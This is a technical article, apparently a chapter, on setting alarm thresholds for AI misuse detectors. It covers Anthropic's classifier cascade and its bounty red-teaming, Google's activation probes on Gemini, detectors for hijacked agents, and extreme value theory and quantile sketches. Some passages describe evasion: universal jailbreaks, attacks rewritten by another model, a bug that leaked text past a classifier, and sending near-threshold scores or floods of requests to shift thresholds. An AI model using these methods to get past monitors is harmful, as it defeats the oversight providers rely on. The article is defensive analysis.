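One vulnerability is too few to compare systems with much confidence. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence for the two-stage cascade is a little stronger. It had five vulnerabilities, while the old rate would give about 10.6, and a count that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The campaigns also differed in the models being protected, half of the questions and the rewards. Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, since the later participants received sample questions with their checklists, which makes the final system's low count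 somewhat more impressive.

A more basic problem is that the red-teamers are not a random sample of future attackers. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found some, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The 1,736 hours of red-teaming are therefore evidence that the final system is hard for people like the participants to break, but they don't establish an upper limit on the share of attacks that a better-equipped group could get through.

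Software bugs can also make a good classifier ineffective. During the 2025 tests, an apparent universal jailbreak depended on an implementation error that let participants receive some text after the classifier had flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs during development and recommend testing the complete system, not just the classifier.

### Google's probes for Gemini

A low alarm rate is harder to achieve for cyber misuse, because requests for help with attacks closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems, and both resemble ordinary programming. Kramár and colleagues studied probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. Unlike Anthropic's system, these probes judge only the user's input, not the reply.

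Google's probe is the first stage of a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper threshold as attacks. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, which makes the final decision. Anthropic's second stage instead checks every exchange that scores above a single threshold. Google's system saves money by also skipping the language model for the highest-scoring prompts, but it treats a harmless prompt that scores above the upper threshold as an attack without checking it further.

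Kramár and colleagues measured nine kinds of error, four on harmless prompts and five on attacks, and combined them into a weighted average. False positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise this average on a separate set of short prompts. A rise of one percentage point in false positives on ordinary traffic counts as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. In the example service, those rises amount to 100,000 more false alarms and 10 more missed requests a day. Although false positives on ordinary traffic have the largest weight, 10,000 of them therefore count only as much as one missed harmful request.

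| Error on test data | Probe averaging over all tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives: very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False positives: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False positives: harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
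| Missed: short attack prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed: very long attack prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several messages | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted average | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The first column shows how averaging can obscure a rare signal within a single prompt. The very long prompts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of them harmless code, and a probe that averages over all of them misses 99% of the attacks. Taking the highest score of any token avoids this problem, but a long prompt has many chances to produce a high score by accident. One such probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average within every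 window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

The selected probe comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the weighted average at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts the probe was uncertain about gave a lower error than either detector alone. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain.

Recall against people who try to evade detection remains poor. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten. The probe with the lowest miss rate on known jailbreaks, 0.8%, also flagged 44% of very long ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has nevertheless put probes based on this work into production.

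These false positive rates are high for a service as large as the one in the example. At 0.7%, the selected probe would raise 70,000 false alarms a day while catching about 91 of the 100 harmful requests, a precision of 0.13%. The true precision may be higher, because the short ordinary prompts in the test were all about programming and so resembled cyber requests more than average traffic does. Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.05% is much lower partly because few people ask questions that resemble weapons research.

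### How much a second stage helps

In the base-rate example, one detector caught 90 of 100 harmful requests and raised about 10,000 false alarms. Suppose a second detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, examines those 10,090 flagged requests, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It keeps 81 of the 90 harmful requests and about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, while overall recall falls from 90% to 81%.

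The calculation is easier with the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. This is how many times more likely a detector is to flag a harmful request than a harmless one. The ratio is 0.9/0.001 = 900 for the first detector and 0.9/0.01 = 90 for the second. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 81,000. The odds that a random request is harmful are about 1 to 100,000, so the odds that a request flagged by both detectors is harmful are about 0.81 to 1, a precision of about 45%.

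Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, apply the same rule to automated tools that test AI systems and decide which attacks succeeded. In their calculated example, 5% of attacks succeed and a crude scorer has a precision of 14%. Adding an independent second judge raises precision to 57%.

Independence is the weak point. Both stages may make the same mistake about the same harmless request, such as a toxicology student's question full of alarming words. In a simple model of this, similar to one that Noumi and colleagues use, the second stage repeats the first stage's verdict on some share of the flagged requests and judges the rest independently. The example then gives:

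| Share of flags on which the second stage repeats the first | Harmful requests kept | False alarms kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 5% | 81 | 595 | 12% |
| 20% | 83 | 2,080 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 86 | 5,050 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

If the two stages share even 5% of their mistakes, most of the benefit is lost. An independent second stage lets through only 1 false alarm in 100, so a few shared mistakes can outnumber its own. Noumi and colleagues conclude that two differently worded prompts to the same model make a poor cascade. They advise using a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule for the second stage.

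Anthropic's cascade combines two kinds of evidence, since the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text. To check whether this helps, Cunningham and colleagues computed rank correlations, which measure how similarly two detectors order the same inputs. The probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than two text classifiers of different sizes. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers, and used less compute. These results slightly overstate how well each pair performs, because the researchers tuned the averaging weights on the test data.

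These correlations come from jailbreak attempts, so they concern the attacks that both detectors miss. The false alarms in the example depend on shared mistakes about harmless requests, and the paper gives no correlation for those. The production figures hint that such shared mistakes are uncommon, since the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system refused only 0.05%, so over 99% of escalated exchanges were allowed. But the probe's threshold is deliberately low, and a stricter threshold on the probe alone would also have cleared many of these exchanges.

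### Good rankings, mostly false alerts

Researchers often summarise a detector with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so it cannot show how many alerts will be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) measured how misleading this can be for detectors that examine the record of an agent's actions after it has finished. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as e-mail or a web browser, and a hijacked agent is one that an outsider has redirected to serve the outsider's goal.

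In eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. Abbasi and colleagues recalculated precision for an attack rate of 2%. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, which many papers would call good. With a threshold fixed on the training data, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. At the 2% attack rate, its precision was therefore 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. At the example service's rate of 1 in 100,000, the same recall and false positive rate would give about one real attack in every 25,000 alerts.

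Precision also depended on the harmless sessions in the test. It was 11.7% when all of them were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them looked like attacks. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless traffic it was measured on. Anthropic's 0.1% on WildChat is a rate for general conversation, and the rate among chemistry students is surely higher.

They also tested a released monitor, AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. With an open model, it achieved an AUROC of 0.930 on recorded agent sessions, but its built-in decision rule had a precision of only 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead, precision was 32% on the recorded sessions but 5.4% on a second, synthetic set.

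Near-perfect results can come from quirks of the test data. One detector that looked only at words had an AUROC of 0.999 on the synthetic sessions and flagged no harmless ones, because it had learned the different templates used to generate attacks and harmless sessions. On the recorded sessions, its AUROC was 0.520, about the same as guessing. None of the detectors trained on the synthetic sessions in the study did better than chance on the recorded ones, though the study covers only two benchmarks and attackers who did not adapt.

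### Zero false positives in a few hundred tests

Anthropic built another classifier, for conversations about nuclear weapons, with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, using risk indicators the agency supplied. Because the agency could not share secrets and Anthropic could not share users' conversations, they tested the classifier on a few hundred synthetic prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

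All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful and 27% were harmless. If the test had 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the false positive rate could be as high as 3.7%. With 900 prompts, the limit would be about 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

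Even that would hold only for prompts like those in the test. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, it flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. It also caught test attacks by Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performs well in production but does not give its false positive rate there.

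A later step corrected the mistakes about the news by summarising many flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that people were discussing current events. A cascade can avoid repeating its own errors in this way when a later stage has information that an earlier one lacked.

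## Setting alarm thresholds with extreme value theory

WildChat holds about a million conversations, so Anthropic could find the score that 0.1% of them exceed by ranking them. Ranking fails when the calibration set is too small for the rarity the provider wants to measure. Among 10,000 harmless requests, there is a 90% chance that none scores above the level that 1 in 100,000 exceed. With extreme value theory, the provider can still estimate that level by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it.

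Setting an alarm threshold for rare harmful requests resembles a problem Dutch engineers faced after the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. They needed dikes high enough for waves larger than any yet recorded, and used extreme value theory to estimate that height. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) applies the theory to streams of computer data. Its detector, SPOT, sets the alarm threshold from the data and a chosen false alarm probability q. A variant, DSPOT, allows for drift in the data.

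### Peaks over threshold

The method starts with an initial threshold t that a modest share of scores exceed, such as the 99th percentile. The amount by which a score exceeds t is its excess. For most common distributions, the excesses come closer and closer to one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, as t rises:

P(X − t > x, given X > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess over t, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very high scores remain fairly common. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ). If ξ is negative, no score can exceed t + σ/|ξ|.

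SPOT chooses the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. If N of the n scores so far exceed t, the level that a new score exceeds with probability q is

z = t + (σ/ξ) [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1],

or t + σ log(N/(qn)) when ξ is 0.

Suppose 1% of scores exceed t, σ is 1 and q is 1 in 100,000. The alarm level is then t + 5.0 for ξ = −0.1, t + 6.9 for ξ = 0 and t + 10.0 for ξ = 0.1. At 10 million requests a day, the correct level gives about 100 false alarms. A small error in ξ changes that number a great deal:

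| ξ used to set the level | Alarm level | False alarms a day if ξ is really −0.1 | If ξ is really 0 | If ξ is really 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | t + 5.0 | 100 | 680 | 1,750 |
| 0 | t + 6.9 | 1 | 100 | 520 |
| 0.1 | t + 10.0 | 0 | 5 | 100 |

The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N, where N is the number of excesses. With 100 excesses it is roughly 0.1, which is the difference between neighbouring rows of the table. Lowering t gives more excesses but includes more ordinary scores, which the curve may not fit.

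The bell curve, whose ξ is 0 in the limit, illustrates that second problem. A provider that set t at the 99th percentile, assumed ξ = 0 and matched σ to the average excess would put the alarm level at 4.67 standard deviations. The correct level for 100 false alarms a day is 4.26, and at 4.67 the provider would get about 15. Estimating ξ from the data gives a slightly negative value and a more accurate alarm level.

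### What SPOT does with each new score

SPOT first calibrates on about 1,000 unlabelled values, with t at their 98th percentile. It then handles each new score in one of three ways:

1. If the score is above the alarm level, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the score out of the fit.
2. If the score is between t and the alarm level, SPOT stores its excess, fits ξ and σ again and recalculates the alarm level.
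3. If the score is no higher than t, SPOT only adds one to its count of scores.

Leaving scores that trigger alarms out of the fit prevents a few extreme attacks from raising the alarm threshold. It also excludes the highest harmless scores, which tends to lower the threshold slightly over time.

With these settings, SPOT starts with only 20 excesses. The standard error of ξ is then about 0.2, so the first alarm levels for a q of 1 in 100,000 are very uncertain. They become more reliable as SPOT collects more excesses.

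On a laptop, SPOT took about 0.35 milliseconds per score in streams of 15,000 values. At that speed, it could keep up with 10 million requests a day, which is about 116 a second. But SPOT stored about 2% of the values, which would be 200,000 excesses after one day of such traffic, and each new fit takes longer as they accumulate. Siffer and colleagues suggest discarding the oldest excesses and note that SPOT can also update the level at fixed intervals.

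DSPOT subtracts the average of the last d unflagged scores from each new score and runs SPOT on the differences. This corrects for a drifting average but not for a change in the shape of the tail. In satellite measurements of a magnetic field, peaks rose above the trend for the first 8,000 minutes and fell below it afterwards. DSPOT's upper alarm level stayed too high after the change because it was still calculated partly from the early peaks.

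### How accurate the levels were in tests

Siffer and colleagues first ran SPOT on random numbers from a bell curve, with q at 1 in 1,000. The alarm level approached the correct value of 3.09, and by the end the size of the calibration set (300 to 5,000 values) made little difference. However, they measured the error in the level itself, and a level just 5% too low would raise the false alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.17%.

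They also tested SPOT on real network traffic containing attacks. Some attackers look for weak points by sending many SYN packets, which ask a computer to open a connection. SPOT monitored the share of SYN packets in each 50-millisecond window, with q set to 1 in 10,000. The windows it flagged contained 86% of the malicious flows (records of traffic between two computers) and under 4% of the harmless ones.

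That 4% is up to 400 times q, but q applies to windows, while the 4% is measured over flows. An alarm flags every flow in its window, including harmless ones. Similarly, a provider that sets q for whole accounts and then flags every request in an account that triggers an alarm could flag a much larger share of harmless requests than q.

Values of q between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 worked well in that test. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) recommends the same range for a similar alarm on mobile-network signalling.

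SPOT did worse on data with strong patterns over time. Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet (2021), in *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-Tailed Time Series*, tested it on the number of Twitter mentions of a company's stock every five minutes. Across the tail levels they checked, the share of values beyond SPOT's alarm threshold differed from the intended share by 0.96 percentage points on average. DSPOT's average error was 1.08 points, so subtracting a moving average did not help here, though it had on artificial waves. Their own neural network, which also let the tail's shape vary over time, had an error of 0.42 points.

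Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, measured false alarms directly, as part of a study on noticing when anomalies contaminate a data stream. A statistical model of normal records scored each new record by how improbable it was, so the tail here is one of unusualness. A peaks-over-threshold fit then set the alarm levels:

| Dataset (features per record) | False positive rate, target 1% | False positive rate, target 0.1% | Anomalies caught at the 0.1% target |
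|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http (3) | 0.96% | 0.01% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp (3) | 1.06% | 0.07% | 67% |
| Mammography (6) | 1.08% | 0.16% | 20% |
| Shuttle (9) | 1.14% | 0.09% | 96% |
| Pendigits (16) | 1.12% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite (36) | 1.78% | 0.38% | 51% |
| Optdigits (64) | 4.13% | 1.21% | 1% |

The levels were accurate at 1% for the first five datasets and far too low for Optdigits. Asadi attributes the failure to the model of normal records, which gets worse as the number of features grows. Setting the levels on the same records that trained the model may have added to the error, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. A provider can avoid this by calibrating on requests that were not used to train the classifier.

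Asadi set out to compare the fitted levels with a plain empirical quantile, found by ranking the data, but reports no figures for the comparison. Even the smallest training set had about 3,000 normal records, enough to locate the 0.1% level by ranking, so we can't tell from the study whether the fit beats ranking or how well it extrapolates beyond the data.

### Fitting or ranking

The value of a fit depends mostly on the number of calibration scores. Suppose q is 1 in 100,000, t is the 99th percentile and the tail above t is exactly exponential, which favours the fit. Standard error formulas then give the typical difference between the true false alarm rate and its target:

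| Harmless calibration scores | Typical error with ranking | Typical error with a fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 18% |
| 10,000,000 | 10% | 6% |

With 10,000 scores, ranking can't provide a threshold, and the threshold from a fitted tail typically gives a false alarm rate that is wrong by a factor of about six. With a full day of traffic at the example service, fitting is only slightly more accurate than ranking, and that gain could easily disappear if the fitted tail has the wrong shape. Fitting makes more sense when scores are few, as with a newly trained classifier, a small business customer or a single hour of traffic.

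*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) uses ranking to give a guarantee with a stated confidence. By the rule of three, a provider can take the highest of 300,000 harmless scores as its alarm level and be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless requests will exceed it. The example service receives 300,000 requests in 43 minutes. The level will often be higher than necessary, which lowers recall, but the method requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

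### What the fitted level does not guarantee

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls a level from a generalised Pareto fit "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The theorem behind the fit describes the limit as t rises towards the end of the tail, but a provider always works with a finite t and a limited number of excesses. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) argues that anyone fitting such tails to language-model scores should check that the curve matches the data and that the estimates stay stable as t changes. The most direct check is to count false alarms on later traffic that was not used in the fit.

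As with ranking, even an exact level controls only the false alarm rate, not the share of harmful requests caught. On the bell-curve scale from the earlier example, a q of 1 in 100,000 puts the level at 4.26. A detector with a shift of 4 then catches about 40 of 100 harmful requests, and a detector with a shift of 2 catches one. On Pendigits, a real dataset, the false alarm rate was nearly correct but recall was 1%.

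*Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) applies extreme value theory to the opposite error, missed detections, by fitting a tail to examples of the class that must be caught. A provider would use known attacks as the examples, so the resulting limit on missed attacks would cover only new attacks like them. The method also assumes that ξ is zero or negative. With a heavy tail (ξ above zero), a threshold that catches nearly every attack might also flag all other traffic.

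**Scores capped at 1.** Many classifiers produce probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) fits tails to similarity scores and assumes a negative ξ because those scores are also bounded. Suppose t is 0.90, σ is 0.05 and, as before, 1% of scores exceed t. With ξ = −0.5, the fitted tail ends at exactly 1 and the alarm level is 0.997. If a noisy estimate gives ξ = 0 instead, the alarm level is 1.25, which no score can reach. Fitting the classifier's raw score, before it becomes a probability, removes the cap and keeps the requests in the same order.

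**Attacks in the calibration data.** SPOT calibrates on unlabelled data, so q is a share of all traffic, not just harmless traffic. Suppose a provider sets the level so that 100 of one day's 10 million scores exceed it. If 600 attacks that day outscored every harmless request, the level would fall among the attacks' scores, and the detector would miss about 500 attacks on a similar day. Attacks can also make the fitted tail look heavier than it is, which raises the level. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* notes that mixing in data from a second source makes the curve fit worse, so a poor fit can itself be a warning of attacks in the data.

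An attacker can repeatedly send a prompt that scores just below the alarm level without ever triggering an alarm. The repetition can also train a self-adjusting detector to accept higher scores. Axelsson noted this weakness, and *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) illustrates it with a shifting threshold. SPOT is vulnerable because it learns from every score between t and the alarm level.

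Suppose SPOT has stored 10,000 excesses from a million scores, with σ = 1, ξ = 0 and an alarm level of t + 6.9. An attacker then sends 500 requests that each score t + 6.5. If ξ stays at 0, σ rises to 1.26 and the alarm level rises to t + 8.8, so an attack that scores t + 8 no longer raises an alarm. The provider could still notice by counting extreme scores, because about 525 scores would be above t + 6, compared with about 25 from harmless traffic alone.

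**Changing traffic.** In an early version of *TRACE-C* (2026), a monitor for grid measurements, a fixed calibration produced 62 alerts, about 90% of them from seasonal change. A threshold that adjusts itself can instead hide a gradual rise in scores. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyses this problem for a simple rule that raises the threshold after each alarm and lowers it slightly otherwise. If scores rise by a total of B, the rule produces B/η extra alarms, where η is its step size, no matter how quickly the rise happens. With B = 1 and η = 0.1, that is 10 extra alarms. They occur almost together if the rise is sudden, but if it is spread over a million requests at a normal alarm rate of 0.1%, they are hard to notice among about 1,000 others.

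### The alert-rate theorem

A provider can also set its threshold based on the number of alarms its reviewers can handle. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, do this with p-values. They define an observation's p-value as the probability, under the detector's model of normal data, of an observation at least as improbable. Their Alert Rate Regulation Theorem states that if N observations come from that model, the expected number with a p-value of β or less is at most βN.

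This holds because each observation has a probability of at most β of getting such a p-value, so the expected number among N observations is at most βN. To get at most M alerts on average, the provider sets β = M/N. With 10 million requests a day and capacity for 500 reviews, β is 1 in 20,000. The same argument works for p-values calculated from harm scores, as in higher criticism.

The average holds even if many requests are copies of each other, because the proof only adds up probabilities. But the alarms then arrive in bursts, so the number in a single day can far exceed the limit. The theorem also doesn't depend on the form of the model, so the same β can work for many detectors, including those whose models change as data arrive.

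Bridges and colleagues tested this on simulated network traffic, with 2,492 detectors producing about 1.57 million scores in 337 minutes. They set β to 0.000215 to get at most one alert a minute, and got 0.64 a minute. Two conventional cut-offs, 0.003 and 0.02, gave about 14 and 50 alerts a minute. At β = 0.000215, 86% of alerts were on records from the attack data, but limiting the alerts meant that the detectors flagged only 0.4% of those records.

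The theorem gives an upper limit, and the actual number of false alarms can be lower when many observations share the same p-value, as happens when a classifier rounds its scores. If 1 in 10,000 harmless requests at the example service got the maximum score, the provider could have about 1,000 false alarms a day or none, but not 100.

Bridges and colleagues also tested a version that recalculates β every minute from the current traffic, so that the number of alerts stays near the limit when volume changes. An attacker can hide a real attack from this version by flooding the service with harmless requests, which pushes β towards zero. They suggest adding a separate detector for sudden rises in volume.

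The theorem avoids the approximation in extreme value theory only by assuming that the model of normal data is correct, even far into its tail. When Bridges and colleagues applied the theorem to real office traffic with a bell-curve model, they expected two alerts among 200 observations and got more than 60. The model's designers had discarded the most unusual 15% of the data before fitting it, so its tails were too thin. Bridges and colleagues treat such an excess as a sign that the model needs refitting. A provider would have to check the flagged requests before refitting, because a wave of attacks also produces more alerts than expected.

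## Tracking extreme quantiles with streaming sketches

The alarm thresholds in the previous section depend on the highest harm scores, but a large service's scores are spread over many servers. Suppose 50 servers have scored a total of 2,000,000 requests, about five hours of traffic at the example service, and a monitor must report the 99.9th percentile of all the scores. Averaging the servers' 99.9th percentiles gives the wrong answer. If an attack raises one server's percentile from 0.6 to 0.99, the average rises by less than 0.01, no matter how many high scores that server has produced.

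Sending every score to one machine would give exact quantiles, but it takes memory and network capacity. The mean and maximum of a stream need only a few stored numbers. Gupta, Singhal and Wu (2024) explain in *Optimal quantile estimation* that finding the exact median in one pass requires memory proportional to the stream's length. A quantile sketch uses far less memory by accepting a small error in rank, which is a score's position when all the scores are in order.

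### Compactors and the KLL sketch

Several of the best quantile sketches use a compactor, a buffer that holds a limited number of scores. When the buffer is full, the compactor sorts the scores, keeps every other one and doubles the weight of those it keeps. A coin flip determines whether it keeps the scores in odd or even positions.

Suppose the buffer holds 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.20, 0.34, 0.51, 0.77 and 0.93. Keeping the odd positions leaves 0.02, 0.11, 0.34 and 0.77, each of which now counts as two scores. Four of the original scores were 0.20 or lower, and the estimate is still four. Five were 0.34 or lower, but the estimate is now six. If the coin had landed the other way, the sketch would have kept the even positions and the estimate would have been four. One compaction therefore changes the count of scores at or below any value by at most the weight of a single score, and the changes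 average zero over the coin flips.

The KLL sketch, named after Karnin, Lang and Liberty, who introduced it in *Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams* (2016), links compactors in a chain. Each compactor passes the scores it keeps to the next, so the scores at successive levels have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. To find the 99.9th percentile, the sketch goes through its stored scores from lowest to highest, adding up their weights until the sum reaches 99.9% of the total weight.

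Suppose every buffer holds 1,000 scores. After 2,000,000 scores, each level could add an error of up to 2,000 ranks, for a total of up to 22,000 across the 11 levels. Because of the coin flips, these errors mostly cancel, so the total is typically at most about 2,800 ranks. The highest levels cause most of the remaining error because their scores have the largest weights.

Karnin and colleagues therefore make the lower buffers smaller, for example each two-thirds the size of the one above it. By their formulas, the typical error in this case rises to at most about 4,000 ranks, but the sketch stores about 3,000 scores instead of 11,000. In their final design, the memory does not depend on the length of the stream.

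### An error as large as the tail

KLL's rank error has an additive bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most εn, where n is the number of scores and the provider chooses ε and δ. With 2,000,000 scores, an ε of 0.1% allows an error of 2,000 ranks, which is the number of scores above the 99.9th percentile. The sketch could therefore return any score from the 99.8th percentile to the maximum, or from 2.88 to about 5 on the bell-curve scale used earlier. If the provider used that score as an alarm threshold, similar traffic could produce anywhere from zero to 4,000 alarms.

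An error of this size can also hide an attack. If harmful requests are as common and score as high as in the earlier example (1 in 10,000, with a shift of 4), the number of requests above the usual 99.9th percentile rises from 2,000 to about 2,164. KLL's guarantee allows an error 12 times that increase. The actual error is often smaller, but the provider cannot tell how large it is on a given day.

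Reducing the permitted error to 20 ranks would require an ε of 0.001% and about 100 times the memory, because the sketch would have to store hundreds of thousands of scores. Keeping only the 2,000 highest scores would give the percentile exactly.

A relative guarantee suits the tail better. If R scores lie above some level, the sketch's estimate of R is off by at most εR. With an ε of 1%, the error at the 99.9th percentile, which 2,000 scores exceed, is at most 20 ranks. The ranks of the 99 highest scores must be exact, because ranks are whole numbers and the error there is less than one. Greater precision would hardly help at the 99.9th percentile, since the number of harmless scores above a fixed level varies by about 45 by chance.

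### Protecting the highest scores

*Relative Error Streaming Quantiles* (Cormode, Karnin and colleagues, 2020) describes a sketch with this kind of guarantee, now called ReqSketch. Its ranks start from the bottom, but reversing the order gives the same accuracy at the top, and the description here uses the reversed version.

A relative guarantee requires more memory than an additive one. With an ε of 1%, a sketch has to keep the top 100 scores, roughly every second one of the next 200, every fourth one of the next 400, and so on. The total grows with the number of doublings, so it increases slowly as the stream gets longer. A random sample of the stream would not work because it would lose most of the top 100.

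*Near-Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantile Estimation via Elastic Compactors*, by Gribelyuk, Sawettamalya and colleagues, describes an ideal summary for when all the data is available at once. It keeps the top 1/ε scores, then scores at ranks that increase by a factor of 1 + ε each time. For 2,000,000 scores and an ε of 1%, it keeps about 1,100 scores. An algorithm that sees each score only once must keep more, because it can't predict which of the current high scores will fall in rank as new ones arrive.

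ReqSketch gets its accuracy by compacting only the lowest scores in each buffer. It divides the buffer into sections and varies how many it compacts each time, following the pattern 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Half of all compactions therefore affect only the lowest section, and very few reach the high scores. With this schedule, memory grows with 1/ε, whereas always compacting the lower half would make it grow with 1/ε².

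Suppose R scores lie above a given level. A compaction that involves only scores below the level doesn't change the count above it. The pattern also ensures that each compaction that includes scores above the level can be matched with a separate set of K scores above it, where K is the size of a section. At most R/K compactions in a buffer can therefore change the count. Each one raises or lowers it at random, so the typical error grows only with √(R/K).

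ReqSketch's memory grows with (1/ε) log^1.5(εn), while the ideal summary's grows with (1/ε) log(εn). Gribelyuk and colleagues nearly closed this gap. They noticed that a stream can make one part of a sketch use a lot of memory, but not every part at once. Their "elastic" compactors grow and shrink, so the sketch can move memory to whichever part needs it.

### Combining sketches from many servers

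A sketch is fully mergeable if the provider can combine sketches in any order and get the same error guarantee, with essentially the same memory, as from a single sketch of all the data. This lets each of the 50 servers summarise its own traffic. To merge two KLL sketches, the monitor joins the buffers at each level and compacts any that are too full.

Full mergeability is hard to prove for relative errors because each compactor must track its position in its pattern. When two ReqSketches merge, the new position combines the two old ones bitwise, and Cormode and colleagues needed a long proof to show that the guarantee still holds. Gribelyuk and colleagues give no way to merge their sketches, so their method does not suit the 50 servers, despite its low memory use.

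Domes and Veselý (2025), in *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors*, simplified the proof by changing the compactor. Their compactor records which stored scores earlier compactions have used instead of following a fixed pattern, so merging two compactors mostly means merging two sorted lists. The memory bound is the same as ReqSketch's, but it is close to the best possible when the merged sketches cover similar numbers of scores, as they would if servers shared traffic evenly.

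In October 2026, Domes and Veselý's *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability* introduced a fully mergeable sketch that needs slightly less memory than the elastic compactors. Domes and Veselý also found a fixable flaw in the original analysis of how often ReqSketch exceeds its error bound. In early experiments with up to a billion items, their sketch was about as accurate as ReqSketch on a single stream and had about half the error when they merged sketches of similar size. Their program is a short proof of concept in Python, whereas the open-source library Apache DataSketches has a production-ready ReqSketch.

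### Errors in value instead of rank

In some applications, the size of a value matters more than its rank. *DDSketch* (Masson, Rim and Lee, 2019) gives the example of 2 million web requests for which the 98.5th percentile of response time was 2 seconds and the 99.5th was 20 seconds. A sketch with a rank error of 0.5% could return either value as the 99th percentile.

DDSketch, which they built at the monitoring company Datadog, limits the error in the value itself. With an error of 1%, a true value of 100 gives an answer between 99 and 101, as Apache Druid's *DDSketches for Approximate Quantiles module* puts it. The sketch counts how many values fall into each of a series of buckets, where each bucket's upper limit is γ times the previous one and

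γ = (1 + α)/(1 − α)

for a permitted error α. With α at 1%, γ is about 1.02. Two sketches with the same γ merge exactly, because the monitor only has to add the counts. If there are too many buckets, the sketch combines the lowest ones, which makes low quantiles inaccurate but leaves the high ones alone.

DDSketch works poorly on harm scores that are probabilities. An error of 1% around 0.99 covers scores from about 0.98 to 1, which may include most of the tail. A provider can avoid this by converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p). A score of 0.99 then becomes 99 and a score of 0.998 becomes 499, and DDSketch can easily separate the two.

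This is equivalent to a histogram of the classifier's raw scores with bars 0.02 wide. About 1,400 bars would cover odds from one in a million to a million to one. The histogram also gives exact counts above every boundary between bars, and higher criticism could check the counts at all these boundaries. A cluster of near-identical prompts would appear as one unusually tall bar.

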